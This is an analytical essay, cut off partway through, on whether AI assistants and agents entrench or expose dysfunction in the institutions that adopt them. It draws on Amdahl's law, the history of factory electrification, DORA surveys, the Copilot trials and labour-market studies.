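# Does AI Assistance Entrench or Expose Dysfunction in the Institutions That Adopt It?

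## What it means for AI to entrench or expose dysfunction

Companies, government agencies, hospitals and universities now use artificial intelligence (AI) for a good part of their paperwork, software and decisions. Some use AI assistants, which answer or draft when a worker asks, and increasingly they use AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little human input. Much of this work follows procedures that nobody designed as a whole, and some of those procedures work badly. AI can entrench a bad procedure by making it faster and cheaper, which gives the institution less reason to fix it. It can also expose the fault so plainly that someone in charge changes the procedure. People who study or run institutions disagree about which outcome is more common. The answer matters beyond office efficiency because some of the institutions adopting AI also oversee the companies that build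 it.

A *dysfunction* is a lasting gap between what a process is for and what it does. For example, a city office might require five signatures to license a pavement café. Three officers check the fire exits, the drains, and the width left for wheelchairs. The other two sign only because the form has a line for them, and one of those lines dates from a department that the city closed years ago. The licence exists to keep pavements safe, but these two signatures add a week of waiting without making them safer.

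Suppose the office buys an AI assistant that fills in the forms, summarises the file for each officer and reminds the slow ones. The office now collects the empty signatures in an afternoon. Applicants stop complaining, the head of the office stops hearing about the problem, and two officers still spend part of their week on work that serves no purpose. To *entrench* a dysfunction is to make the process faster, cheaper or harder to question without correcting the dysfunction.

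Now suppose that the same software keeps a log, which shows that two of the five officers open each file for four seconds and have never refused one. Exposure requires that someone with the authority to act sees this, so the software has *exposed* the dysfunction if the log reaches the head of the office, who can strike lines off the form. It isn't enough for the log to reach the clerk who runs the software, who lacks that authority and probably knew already.

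Dropping the requirement for the two signatures would be a *redesign*, a change to who does what, in what order and by what rule. Letting the software sign for the two officers would feel much the same to the applicant, but it would be a *workaround*, which relieves the pressure and leaves the dysfunction in place. An officer who never refuses an application may still be the reason nobody submits a dangerous one, and a log of file openings can't show whether that is so. Somebody has to check for this deterrent effect before removing the requirement.

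### Four questions to ask of each case

1. Did the institution's final output change, or only the task that AI sped up?
2. Did anyone with authority learn of the dysfunction?
3. Did the institution change the process?
4. Did the change remove the dysfunction, or work around it?

For the café office, the final output is sound licensing decisions, and completed forms are only a step towards them. The distinction matters because most available figures on AI at work measure tasks rather than final output. Whether anyone knows about a fault and whether the process changes are also separate questions, since managers often leave a known fault alone for years and sometimes change a process for unrelated reasons, such as a budget cut. An institution whose output rises while nobody learns anything may look successful, and it is if its process was already sound, but otherwise it has probably entrenched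 a fault.

### Why speeding up one step may achieve little

A report takes ten working days: four to draft, two to review and four to approve. If AI makes drafting four times faster, the drafter finishes in one day, but the person waiting for the report still waits seven, a cut of only 30%. Even instant drafting would only bring the total down to six days. In general, if a step takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s) times faster. Here p is 0.4 and s is 4, which gives about 1.4. This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors.

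In real offices, the gap between processing time and working time can be far larger. In *Reengineering Work*, the management consultant Michael Hammer (1990) passed on one insurer's estimate that an application spent 22 days in process but was worked on for only 17 minutes. A tool that did all of that work instantly would shorten the 22 days by only 17 minutes.

When jobs keep arriving, faster writing can even delay finished work. Suppose reviewers can handle 10 drafts a week and writers produce 9, so every draft gets reviewed. Then AI lets the writers produce 18. Output rises only to 10 a week, and the backlog grows by 8 a week. After ten weeks, 80 drafts are waiting, and a new one must wait eight weeks for review. Review is the *bottleneck*, the step whose capacity limits the output of the whole process. The *pass-through*, the share of a gain on one task that shows up in final output,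 is about 11%, because nine extra drafts a week yield only one extra finished piece.

There is some evidence that this happens in practice. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's agent Codex, cites research by Demirer and colleagues in which large gains on tasks only partly reached final output, because later human steps held them back. It also cites related work that found the largest gains where AI could carry out a chain of activities without handing over to a person in the middle.

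An institution with such a queue can hire more reviewers, but to keep up with 18 drafts a week it needs 80% more of them, which is expensive and may use up whatever the AI saved. It can also review less. If reviewers spend a little over half as long on each draft as they used to, the queue stops growing, but the mistakes they miss turn up later. A third option is to redesign the process. Reviewers might agree on an outline before anyone drafts, or see only the risky drafts while writers check the routine ones against a list. Handing the reviewing to a second AI tool could be a redesign, but it amounts to less review if nobody tests whether the tool catches what the reviewers caught.

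A backlog of 80 drafts is hard for a manager to miss, and this is perhaps the simplest way AI could expose a dysfunction. But the manager sees a shortage of reviewers, and can't tell from the length of the queue whether the review was ever worth doing.

### The changes that a technology needs before it pays off

Economists use the term *complementary changes* for the new skills, roles, rules and data that a technology needs before it produces gains. Their favourite example is the electric motor. Edison opened central generating stations in 1881, but electric motors still supplied only about 5% of mechanical power in American manufacturing in 1899, according to David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). The large gains came two decades later. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports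 that total factor productivity in American manufacturing, which is output relative to labour and capital together, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

Their explanation is based on the layout of the factory. Steam power reached the machines through overhead shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. At first, many owners kept this arrangement and used electric motors to turn sections of the shafting, each of which drove a group of machines. Owners could build on a single storey, put machines in the order of the work and stop one department without stopping the rest only when every machine had its own motor. Energy was too small a cost to be the main saving. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites estimates that energy made up between 0.5% and 3% of production costs, while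 moving materials around took over 20% of the average factory's wage bill.

The owners who delayed were mostly being sensible, because scrapping a serviceable plant didn't pay. Damron traced individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 and found that those that electrified became more productive than those that did not. But water-powered factories, which had already sunk money into their old equipment, were less likely to switch than steam-powered ones. Corporations switched more readily than partnerships or individual owners, probably because they could raise the money, and factories close to a hydropower plant were also more likely to switch. David and Wright add that wages also rose sharply in the 1920s, after mass immigration from Europe ended, and that technology alone cannot explain the surge in productivity.

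The story of electrification is a limited guide to AI. David himself warned against using its dates to predict the future of computers. The belt-and-shaft factory was also a sensible design for a single big engine, so it had no dysfunction for electricity to expose. Electrification is therefore good evidence that the gains come from redesign, but hardly any evidence that a new technology reveals faults.

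Hammer argued that companies had little to show for heavy spending on computers because they used them to speed up faulty old procedures. He thought they should throw those procedures out and start again. His best example is Ford, which in the early 1980s employed more than 500 people in North America to pay its suppliers. Managers planned to cut about 20% of them by tidying procedures and installing new computer systems. Then they looked at Mazda, which did the job with five people. Even allowing for Mazda's smaller size, Ford's department was about five times too big.

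Ford's clerks spent most of their time on cases where the purchase order, the receiving document and the supplier's invoice disagreed. A better computer system would have helped them investigate these cases faster. Instead, Ford told its suppliers to stop sending invoices. A clerk at the loading dock now checked each delivery against a database of orders, and the computer prepared the cheque. This replaced the rule "we pay when we receive the invoice" with "we pay when we receive the goods", and Ford needed 75% fewer people where it made the change.

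Ford scores well on all four questions, but its top managers saw the dysfunction because they happened to look at a competitor, not because the computers exposed it. Without that comparison, the original computer project might well have entrenched the old procedure, with 400 clerks instead of 500.

Hammer sold this kind of advice for a living and chose his examples accordingly, so they show that redesign can work but are little evidence of how often it does. He admitted that the result was uncertain. *Revisiting Reengineering*, in strategy+business, reports that critics came to condemn the movement as a heartless and failed fad, and that from 1995 Hammer and two other founders apologised in public. His diagnosis could still be right, but redesign is not a reliable remedy, since a great many companies tried it on his advice and regretted it.

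### The productivity J-curve

A new technology may at first make an institution look worse if the complementary changes take time and money. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. A company that adopts a technology such as AI spends heavily on training, new procedures and data. Accountants count the wages but not the know-how they pay for, so measured productivity dips. Later the know-how increases output with little further spending, and measured productivity rises above its original level.

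McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, tested the idea on tens of thousands of American manufacturers, using surveys they helped the Census Bureau design. The surveys covered AI from before chatbots, such as machine vision and predictive maintenance. They found that productivity dipped, and that the dip was not an accounting illusion, since half-finished goods piled up and profits fell. Within firms, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use between 2012 and 2017 was associated with about 2% lower productivity. From 2017 to 2021, early adopters that survived grew somewhat faster than other firms in sales, jobs and output per worker. McElheran and colleagues say these later gains are less certain than the early losses, since firms that were going to do well anyway may account for part of them. They also could not tell when the losses give way to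 gains.

The productivity losses were concentrated in plants at least 25 years old, which dropped management practices that had worked. Fewer frontline workers reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets, and by the study's estimate this accounts for roughly half of the loss. Factories use these practices to find out what is going wrong. "Lean" factories also keep stocks of half-finished goods low so that a defect stops the line and somebody notices. AI therefore seems to have weakened the older plants' means of exposing dysfunction. The estimate assumes that a plant's expertise in AI affects its productivity only through its use of AI. Nobody can test this directly, so the exact share is less reliable than the direction of the effect.

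Managers can also use the J-curve to excuse disappointing results. For a year or two, a company in the curve's initial dip can have the same figures as one that has only sped up a bad process. An observer can tell them apart by checking whether anyone is changing the process.

### Trials, surveys and targets

Comparing survey respondents who chose to use AI with those who did not can mislead, because the two groups differ in other ways. Big, well-equipped plants, for example, both buy AI and produce more. In the same study's 2021 data, plants with one standard deviation more AI use had about 10% higher value added when McElheran and colleagues adjusted only for the plants' other analytics software. Once they also adjusted for size, industry, management and equipment, the heavier users were 1.3% *less* productive.

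A randomised trial avoids this problem by using a lottery to decide who gets the tool, so that the groups differ only by chance and any sizeable gap between them comes from the tool. But trials tend to be short and to cover a single task, with the rest of the institution kept unchanged. They can reliably show whether a task got faster, but are poor at detecting whether anyone redesigned anything.

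*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review, reports productivity gains of 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in experiments in real workplaces. Gains were generally lower still in natural experiments, where circumstances rather than researchers decide who gets the tool. We would expect this pattern if some of the gains on individual tasks were lost before they reached the institution. The pattern doesn't prove that, because the studies also differ in their tasks and workers, and more than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks.

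Researchers have to choose what to count, whatever the design of their study. Johnston and colleagues counted tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens a month in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. The paper calls this growth in output, but token counts measure the volume of text, so the increase doesn't show that the lawyers settle 13 times as many contracts.

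A token count is harmless as a rough sign of who has taken up the tool, but not when a manager rewards people for it, because anyone can run up tokens without doing more work. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. People find the easiest way to raise the number, which is seldom to do the work it was supposed to track. If the café office set its officers a daily target for signatures, the two who check nothing would score highest.

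## Four answers and what each predicts

People who argue about AI in institutions tend to hold one of four views, which differ most clearly in what they predict for institutions that work badly and those that work well.

| View | An institution that works badly | An institution that works well |
|---|---|---|
| AI amplifies what is there | Gets worse | Gets better |
| AI exposes faults | Someone repairs it | Changes little, as there is little to expose |
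| AI damages institutions | Gets worse | Gets worse too |
| Organisations change slowly | Changes little for years | Changes little for years |

A person can hold more than one of these views. But a badly run agency that gets worse after adopting AI fits both the amplifier view and the damage view, so stories about troubled institutions do little to distinguish them. A well-run institution that adopts AI is a better test.

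### AI amplifies what is there

The usual source for this view is DORA, a research programme on how software teams work, which became part of Google Cloud in 2018. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) describes AI as an amplifier of the strengths of well-run organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones.

The reasoning is that an AI tool works within a team's existing process rather than changing it. A team with good automated tests can let AI write far more code, because the tests catch bad changes within minutes. A team without such tests releases bad changes faster. The tool also copies the team's habits. In the DevOps Paradox podcast episode *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), Viktor Farcic explains that an agent told to add a feature reads how the team already does things and does the same, so a team with unreliable tests gets more of them.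 DORA's foreword describes a pilot at Adidas in which teams that could work independently and got fast feedback reported gains of 20–30%, while teams whose work depended on the company's central planning software saw little or no benefit.

DORA's researchers surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals between 13 June and 21 July 2025. They also collected more than 100 hours of qualitative data, including interviews with 78 people, almost all of them in the United States. They derived seven team profiles from the survey answers. The "harmonious high-achievers" (20% of respondents) deliver good software quickly without burning out. Another 17% are "constrained by process", which means their systems are reliable but inefficient procedures take up their effort. Another 11% face a "legacy bottleneck", where unstable systems keep them reacting to breakdowns.

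The obvious test of amplification would compare what AI does for the high-achievers with what it does for the teams constrained by process. DORA instead tested organisational capabilities one at a time. The researchers started with 15 candidates and kept the seven that appeared to change AI's effect:

- a clear policy on AI that staff know about
- good internal data
- AI tools that can use that data
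- careful version control, which means saving changes often and being able to undo them
- work in small batches
- a focus on the user
- a good internal platform, which is a set of technical services that many teams share

To show amplification, it isn't enough to show that AI users do well. Write A for how much a team uses AI and C for how strong it is in some capability, with 0 as the average for both. A simple model is then

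performance = a + bA + cC + dAC

and one extra unit of AI use changes performance by b + dC. If d is zero, AI helps strong and weak teams equally and amplifies nothing. If d is positive, strong teams gain more. But the claim that AI magnifies *dysfunction* requires b + dC to be negative for weak teams, so that they would have done better without the extra AI. Suppose b and d are both 0.1. A team one unit above average then gains 0.2, and a team one unit below average gains nothing. The gap between them widens, yet AI has harmed neither.

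Most of DORA's results look like that example. In organisations with good internal data, heavier AI use went with better organisational performance, and in those with very poor data the researchers could not establish any difference. People who rarely saved their changes still gained from AI, but they gained less. User focus is the exception, because heavier AI use went with *worse* team performance where teams paid little attention to their users. One capability is weak evidence for a claim about dysfunction in general. Some capabilities also have drawbacks, since heavy AI users reported more friction in organisations with good platforms.

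All of this comes from one questionnaire, in which each respondent rated their own use of AI, their organisation's capabilities and its performance. A cheerful respondent may rate all three highly, though that alone would produce simple correlations more readily than amplification. Another problem is that DORA's measure of AI adoption includes trust in AI's output, and people presumably trust a tool more once it has worked for them. Its measure of whether AI can use internal data also includes how often the respondent retrieves company information with AI, which is itself a kind of AI use.

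People are also poor judges of what AI does for them. DORA cites a trial in which AI slowed developers by 19%, though they believed it had made them 20% more efficient. The executive summary calls the seven capabilities "proven to amplify" AI's benefits, but according to a footnote, the results should be read as comparisons between people rather than as effects. The survey is decent evidence that teams with certain habits get more out of AI, but weak evidence that AI makes bad organisations worse.

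A convincing test of the amplifier view would be a randomised trial that measured each team's performance beforehand and took its results from the teams' own systems. If weak teams gained as much as strong ones, the view would be wrong. Researchers could also follow the gap between strong and weak teams over several years, but DORA's changing categories make this difficult. The industry analyst firm RedMonk (2025) notes that the profiles replaced an older ranking of teams as low, medium, high or elite performers.

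*DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that DORA announced in about the first week of September that it would not run a survey in 2026, and that it is moving towards observational research. Circei runs a company that sells engineering metrics, and so has an interest in the gap this leaves, but thought the decision sensible because an annual survey can't keep up with AI. In *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026), Riggins, a journalist who had covered the decision, recalled that 61% of developers in the 2025 survey had never interacted with an AI agent. DORA's evidence is therefore mostly about assistants, and amplification might be stronger or weaker now that agents do whole tasks.

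### AI exposes faults and invites redesign

*AI reveals what's broken about organisations today* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, accepts that AI amplifies existing problems but draws a more hopeful conclusion. It calls AI "an amplifier and a revealer" and gives three reasons.

When managers hire and promote by personal judgement, a complaint about discrimination becomes an argument about one manager's intentions, which is hard to settle. With an algorithm, an auditor can examine the training data and decision rules and compare outcomes across groups. The company can then adjust the algorithm, which CEPS thinks is often easier than changing a culture.

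Software that assigns tasks or plans shifts has a similar effect on management. Somebody has to write down what the software should optimise, and other people can then dispute that goal. The software also records workloads, targets and breaks, so the company can check whether certain ways of planning work drive people to leave.

Managers tend to blame personalities or "culture" when people fail to cooperate, but when AI agents fail to cooperate, engineers examine how they defined each agent's role, what information it received and who checked its output. CEPS asks whether many human failures also come from the structure of the work. If so, the engineers' questions would be the right ones to ask about an ordinary department.

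This argument is plausible, but it includes no example of an institution that found a fault this way and then fixed it. Some faults also don't appear in logs. If someone gives shift-planning software a bad target, its records will show that it meets the target. In the older American factories that McElheran and colleagues studied, AI adoption coincided with fewer frontline workers looking at performance figures.

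CEPS cautions that too few people have the power to act on what AI reveals. European law requires transparency and human oversight for AI used in employment, and it gives people who work through online platforms some rights to a human review of automated decisions. Employees elsewhere have much less protection from algorithmic management. CEPS wants workers and their representatives to see the data and help design the systems, because otherwise exposing problems achieves nothing. Exposing a problem also achieves little when the person in charge benefits from it. For example, a manager may rely on a schedule that exhausts the staff to stay within budget.

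Even a willing manager has to decide how much to change. In *Power and Prediction* (2022), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguish point solutions from system solutions. A point solution improves one decision, and an organisation can adopt it without changing anything else. A system solution brings a benefit only if other decisions change too. Suppose the café office buys software that estimates the risk of each application. The software is a point solution if officers still check every file in the same order. It becomes a system solution if the office licenses low-risk cafés immediately and sends its inspectors to the others, which changes several people's jobs.

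Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also argue that faults stay hidden because organisations cope with things they can't predict by adopting fixed rules and safety margins, and over time people forget what uncertainty a rule was for. One of their examples is the airport. Travellers who can't predict the traffic leave home early, and airports have built shops and lounges for the long wait. An app that predicts the journey accurately would remove much of the reason for the lounge, but the airport has little reason to welcome it because it earns money from the shops.

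Better prediction therefore gives people a reason to question a rule, but doesn't force them to. A single department can buy a point solution without asking the others. A system solution shifts authority from some people to others, and those who lose it may resist. Many institutions will probably stop at the point solution, which in a bad process may be only a workaround.

DORA also found that heavier AI use went with better organisational performance mainly where teams regularly mapped and reviewed the whole path from an idea to the customer. Such a map might show that code review is the bottleneck. People can draw it on a whiteboard without AI, just as Ford's managers needed no computer to learn from Mazda. The finding comes from the same questionnaire as DORA's others, but it suggests that AI helps after people have found the fault, which differs somewhat from CEPS's view.

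If AI invites redesign, institutions that adopt it should redesign their work more often than similar institutions that don't, and their managers should be able to name something the AI revealed. A reorganisation after adoption is weak evidence on its own, because institutions reorganise all the time. The strongest evidence against this answer would be repeated cases in which AI's records showed a fault to the person in charge, who did nothing about it.

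### AI damages even sound institutions

The Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions". They use "institutions" to mean things like the rule of law and the free press, rather than a single court or newspaper. They argue that such institutions last because they can adapt without losing their legitimacy, and that they can adapt because the people inside them work together, take intellectual risks and challenge the way things are done. Hartzog and Silbey think AI undermines all this through its *affordances*, the kinds of use that its design makes easy, and they describe three mechanisms.

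AI erodes expertise. In the podcast conversation *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?*, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed how it can do this whether it is accurate or inaccurate. If a tool is nearly always right, people stop practising the skill, and after some years they can't tell when the tool is wrong. If it is often wrong, its errors get into the work of everyone who relies on it.

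AI assistance also bypasses deliberation. People accept a court's judgment partly because a judge weighed the reasons, wrote them down and can be overruled on appeal. A system that goes straight to an answer skips the reasoning during which a judge might notice that a rule is producing unjust results.

Finally, AI assistance isolates people from one another. A new clerk who asks a chatbot how to fill in a confusing form doesn't ask the colleague at the next desk. The colleague never learns that the form confuses everybody, and the two never complain about it together.

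All three mechanisms would make it harder for an institution to discover its own faults. If Hartzog and Silbey are right, a sound institution could adopt AI, produce more for several years, and become steadily less able to notice when something goes wrong. Its output would look fine for most of that time, so a study that measured only output would miss the damage.

In a response to Hartzog and Silbey's article, Andrew Perlman says he thinks they implicitly compare AI with ideal institutions, in which courts always hold the powerful to account and universities foster free inquiry. Real institutions fall well short of this. Hartzog and Silbey do admit that institutions are fragile and sometimes ineffective, but Perlman wants them to examine how bad the present problems are and when AI might reduce them. The law blog Indisputably reprints the summaries of both papers in *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*

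Whether AI appears to help an institution can depend on what the institution is compared with. Imagine a court that takes two years to decide a small claim, so that many people with good cases give up. If AI-assisted drafting cut the wait to two months, the court would serve the public better, even if its judgments were a little less thoughtful than an ideal judge's. Perlman is right that critics should count this improvement. But a comparison with today's court is not enough, because Hartzog and Silbey are describing a decline over time. If the judges gradually lose the ability to spot a bad draft, the court could be better than before in year two and worse in year ten. The proper comparison is with the same court in year ten without AI. Nobody can observe that, but similar courts that adopted AI at different times would give some idea.

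Their remedies also seem milder than their diagnosis. The podcast conversation covered this tension and the case for building AI tools for particular institutions instead of deploying general-purpose ones everywhere. If a purpose-built tool can be safe, the harm depends on how people design and use AI, and "death sentence" is too strong.

There is a little evidence on isolation. DORA's researchers wondered whether developers who rely on AI would talk to colleagues less and feel more alone, but they found no link between AI use and feeling connected to other people, though they said it may be too early to see one. Software teams also differ from civic institutions, and people can feel connected to colleagues they no longer ask for help. The factory study gives Hartzog and Silbey some support, but the damage was concentrated in older plants, which suggests it depends on circumstances, as Perlman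 would expect.

Hartzog and Silbey say that AI undermines the vital features of institutions "at every turn", so in principle a single counterexample would refute them. A well-run court or newspaper would be one if it used AI heavily for several years and its staff could still do the work without it, still argued with each other and still caught bad decisions. Refuting the weaker claim that AI usually undermines these features would take many such cases.

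### Little changes until organisations do

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They separate four steps that people often conflate: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. The early steps can be fast, but the last can go only as fast as organisations retrain people, rewrite rules and find out what is safe, which takes longest where mistakes are most dangerous.

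They also warned against reading too much into the number of users. One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it only occasionally, so their use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

On this view, an office that buys AI and changes nothing else won't entrench or expose much dysfunction for a long time. The office may not be free to change, particularly in government, where, as Jennifer Pahlka has argued, a process often follows from rules that have piled up over decades. The productivity J-curve is one reason to expect disappointing results in the first years.

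Individual use has spread quickly since the essay appeared. By the summer of 2025, 90% of DORA's respondents used AI at work. Reorganisation has also been fast in at least one company. Coelho discussed figures from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its engineers merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. Git, the standard software for tracking versions of code, could not handle that volume, so Anthropic replaced it with its own system, Scion.

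Replacing a central tool within months is hard to reconcile with a timescale of decades. It looks somewhat like what the exposure view predicts, since the extra volume made a bottleneck impossible to ignore and the company removed it. But Git's limit was one of capacity, which is not necessarily a dysfunction, and merged changes measure activity rather than useful software. Riggins's first reaction to the figures was to ask what all the changes were for. Anthropic is also a very atypical adopter, because it makes the technology and has strong reasons to reorganise around it.

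The evidence for software developers in general is less clear. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers saving ten or more hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Only 28% reported noticeably less friction than before AI, and engineering leaders said they spend more time than developers do managing and correcting AI output.

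Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the low figure for friction if companies have changed their tools and little else. The drop in time saved fits less well, because slow change should produce a slow rise rather than a fall of more than half. Part of the drop may be perception, since people who have used AI for a couple of years may no longer know clearly how long the work would take without it. An early dip in productivity doesn't explain much by now, because DORA's separate May 2026 report on AI's return on investment puts that dip in the first one to three months, according to DevOps Paradox.

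People have taken up AI faster than a theory of slow change would suggest, and a leading AI company has reorganised quickly. It is still unclear whether ordinary companies and agencies are also reorganising quickly. Defenders of the slow view should say what would change their minds, since they can always reply that heavy use is mere adoption and that the real change lies ahead. A fair test is whether, within the next few years, a large share of ordinary institutions change who does what because of AI and improve their final output as a result. Researchers can already check one prediction of the slow view, which is that an employer's final output should hardly change if it gives its staff an AI assistant but leaves their jobs the same.

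## Office assistants added to jobs that stayed the same

Microsoft tested that prediction on its own product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant in Outlook, Teams and Word that drafts text, summarises email chains and takes meeting notes. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports on a randomised trial with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A lottery gave half of the workers access, and the firms agreed to keep to its result for six months. Workers did not have to use Copilot for any particular task, and their jobs otherwise stayed the same.

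Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, whose marketing team recruited the firms, so the participants were probably keener on AI than most. But the researchers relied on records from Microsoft's software of when people opened emails, joined meetings and edited documents, not on anyone's opinion of the tool. The records left out the content of messages and documents, so the trial measures time well but doesn't measure the quality of work.

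| Measure, per worker | Before the trial | Change for everyone offered Copilot | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a week on email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email conversations answered a week | 13.6 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Hours a week in blocks free of email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Hours a week in Teams meetings | 5.2 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Documents completed a week | 0.76 | No clear change | No clear change |
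| Hours from start to finish of a shared document | 288 | −42 | −73 |

Regular users are people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The lottery decided who got access, not who became a regular user, so Dillon and colleagues estimated regular users' savings indirectly. The two email figures imply that access turned about 36% of workers into regular users, and dividing 1.3 hours by 0.36 gives 3.6. This assumes that people who used Copilot only occasionally saved no time. If they did save some, 3.6 hours is too high. The 1.3-hour figure is more useful to an employer deciding whether to buy licences for everyone, since many of the licences will go largely unused.

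Some of the saving may also come from people handling email in batches. The records count short gaps between emails as email time, and regular users had fewer, more concentrated sessions. Batching still helps people who want uninterrupted time. But regular users answered about as many conversations as before and did not reply noticeably faster, so their colleagues probably saw little difference.

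### Why inboxes changed and meetings did not

People used Copilot in Teams more than in any other program, yet they spent as long in meetings as before. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report by Dillon, Jaffe and two others, suggests that because good automatic notes make meetings more useful, people may fill the time they save by moving other work, such as brainstorming, into meetings.

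Dillon and colleagues prefer another explanation, which is that people can change how they handle their own inbox but need others' agreement to change a meeting. If eight people have a weekly meeting scheduled for an hour, one of them can rely on good automatic notes and leave early, but can't end the meeting for the other seven. The records fit this explanation better. If people had been using meetings for new purposes, the mix of meetings should have shifted, and it barely did. The only habit that changed slightly was arriving late or leaving early, which people can decide for themselves.

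Copilot seems to save time on tasks that people can do differently without permission, even when those tasks involve colleagues. People finished shared documents about a quarter faster, and a lead author who uses Copilot to keep up with other people's edits doesn't need anyone's agreement. The document results are less certain than the email ones, since more than half of the participants did not use Word regularly.

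The rollout made coordination unlikely. Each firm could buy only 300 licences, and the typical participant had one close colleague with access, so managers had little reason to redesign a department around the tool. Dillon et al. compared participants who had more close colleagues with Copilot to those who had fewer, and found no clear difference. But even in the half with more, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average, so the trial can't show what happens when a whole team gets it.

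The trial suggests that employers influence how much people use Copilot. People with access used it in 6% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and 75% at the firm with the highest. Which firm someone worked for predicted their use about twice as well as how they had worked before the trial. Training or management could explain this, but the researchers could not observe either.

The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describes a similar contrast between workplaces. Traditional companies often changed their organisation very little, even when individuals became more productive. In open-source software, where contributors largely choose their own tasks, programmers with AI spent less time managing projects and more time writing code.

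### Where the saved time went

Six months may be too short for time savings to affect anything else. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) covers a longer period. In late 2024 the two economists surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching. Chatbot users thought they saved 2.8% of their working time on average, or about an hour in a 37-hour week.

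*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), an updated version of the research, follows the records to two years after the launch of ChatGPT. Chatbot users earned 4–9% more than similar non-users, but they already earned more before ChatGPT existed. When Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay and hours changed, they found no difference between users and non-users, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. They also found no effect on the pay of people who used chatbots every day or who said they saved more than an hour a day.

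The updated study's 2% limit is too loose to rule out that employers passed on half of a 2.8% time saving, which would raise pay by 1.4%. The 2025 version had a tighter limit of 1% and estimated that only 3–7% of workers' productivity gains reached their pay. Pay and hours also do not measure final output. An accountant may do better work for the same salary, and the researchers could not check whether firms did better because their financial data on firms stopped in 2022.

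People's tasks changed more than their pay. About 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took longer breaks. Even where employers did nothing to support chatbots, about 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of them. The share was about 17% where employers encouraged chatbots, bought them or trained people to use them. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that employers are reorganising work before any change shows up in pay or hours.

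Much of this hardly counts as reorganising. About 42% of the new AI-related tasks consisted of producing material with a chatbot, such as marketing copy, and another 35% consisted of checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. The remaining quarter or so, which includes writing rules for AI and fitting it into existing procedures, comes closest to redesign. Many teachers reported that they now had to detect homework written by AI, and 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work of some kind because of AI. Asking teachers to detect AI-written homework is a workaround, whereas a school could redesign its assessment by having pupils write in class or explain their essays aloud.

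*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) found even less evidence of change in a broader survey, based on face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries in 2024. Only 12% used generative AI in their jobs. People who adopt AI may already be in jobs that are changing for other reasons, so Henseke compared similar occupations in countries where AI had spread to different degrees. The comparison showed no clear effect on whether workers reported losing old tasks or gaining new ones.

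The result does not contradict the Danish one. Humlum and Vestergaard picked the occupations where chatbots were most likely to matter and asked directly about tasks that chatbots had created, while Henseke covered all kinds of work and used questions about new technology in general. With so few users, a real change in their jobs could be too small to detect. Henseke also found that, in occupations suited to AI, people with a say in workplace decisions were more likely to adopt it. The people using the tools may therefore be better placed than most to get a bad procedure changed, though there is no sign yet that they have done so.

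Executives can see more of an organisation's final output than their employees can. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, mostly around the end of 2025. It found that 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said AI had made no difference to sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had made no difference to the number of employees. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

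An executive would struggle to notice a 1% gain, because prices, customers and competitors change sales per employee by far more than that. The survey is good evidence against large effects at most firms, but it could have missed small ones. It also doesn't show which firms had changed anyone's job.

### Copilot in the British government

Two British government evaluations show how much the findings depend on what evaluators measure. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2025) covers a three-month trial with 20,000 civil servants in late 2024. Users said Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or more than two hours a week, which is about twice what Danish chatbot users reported.

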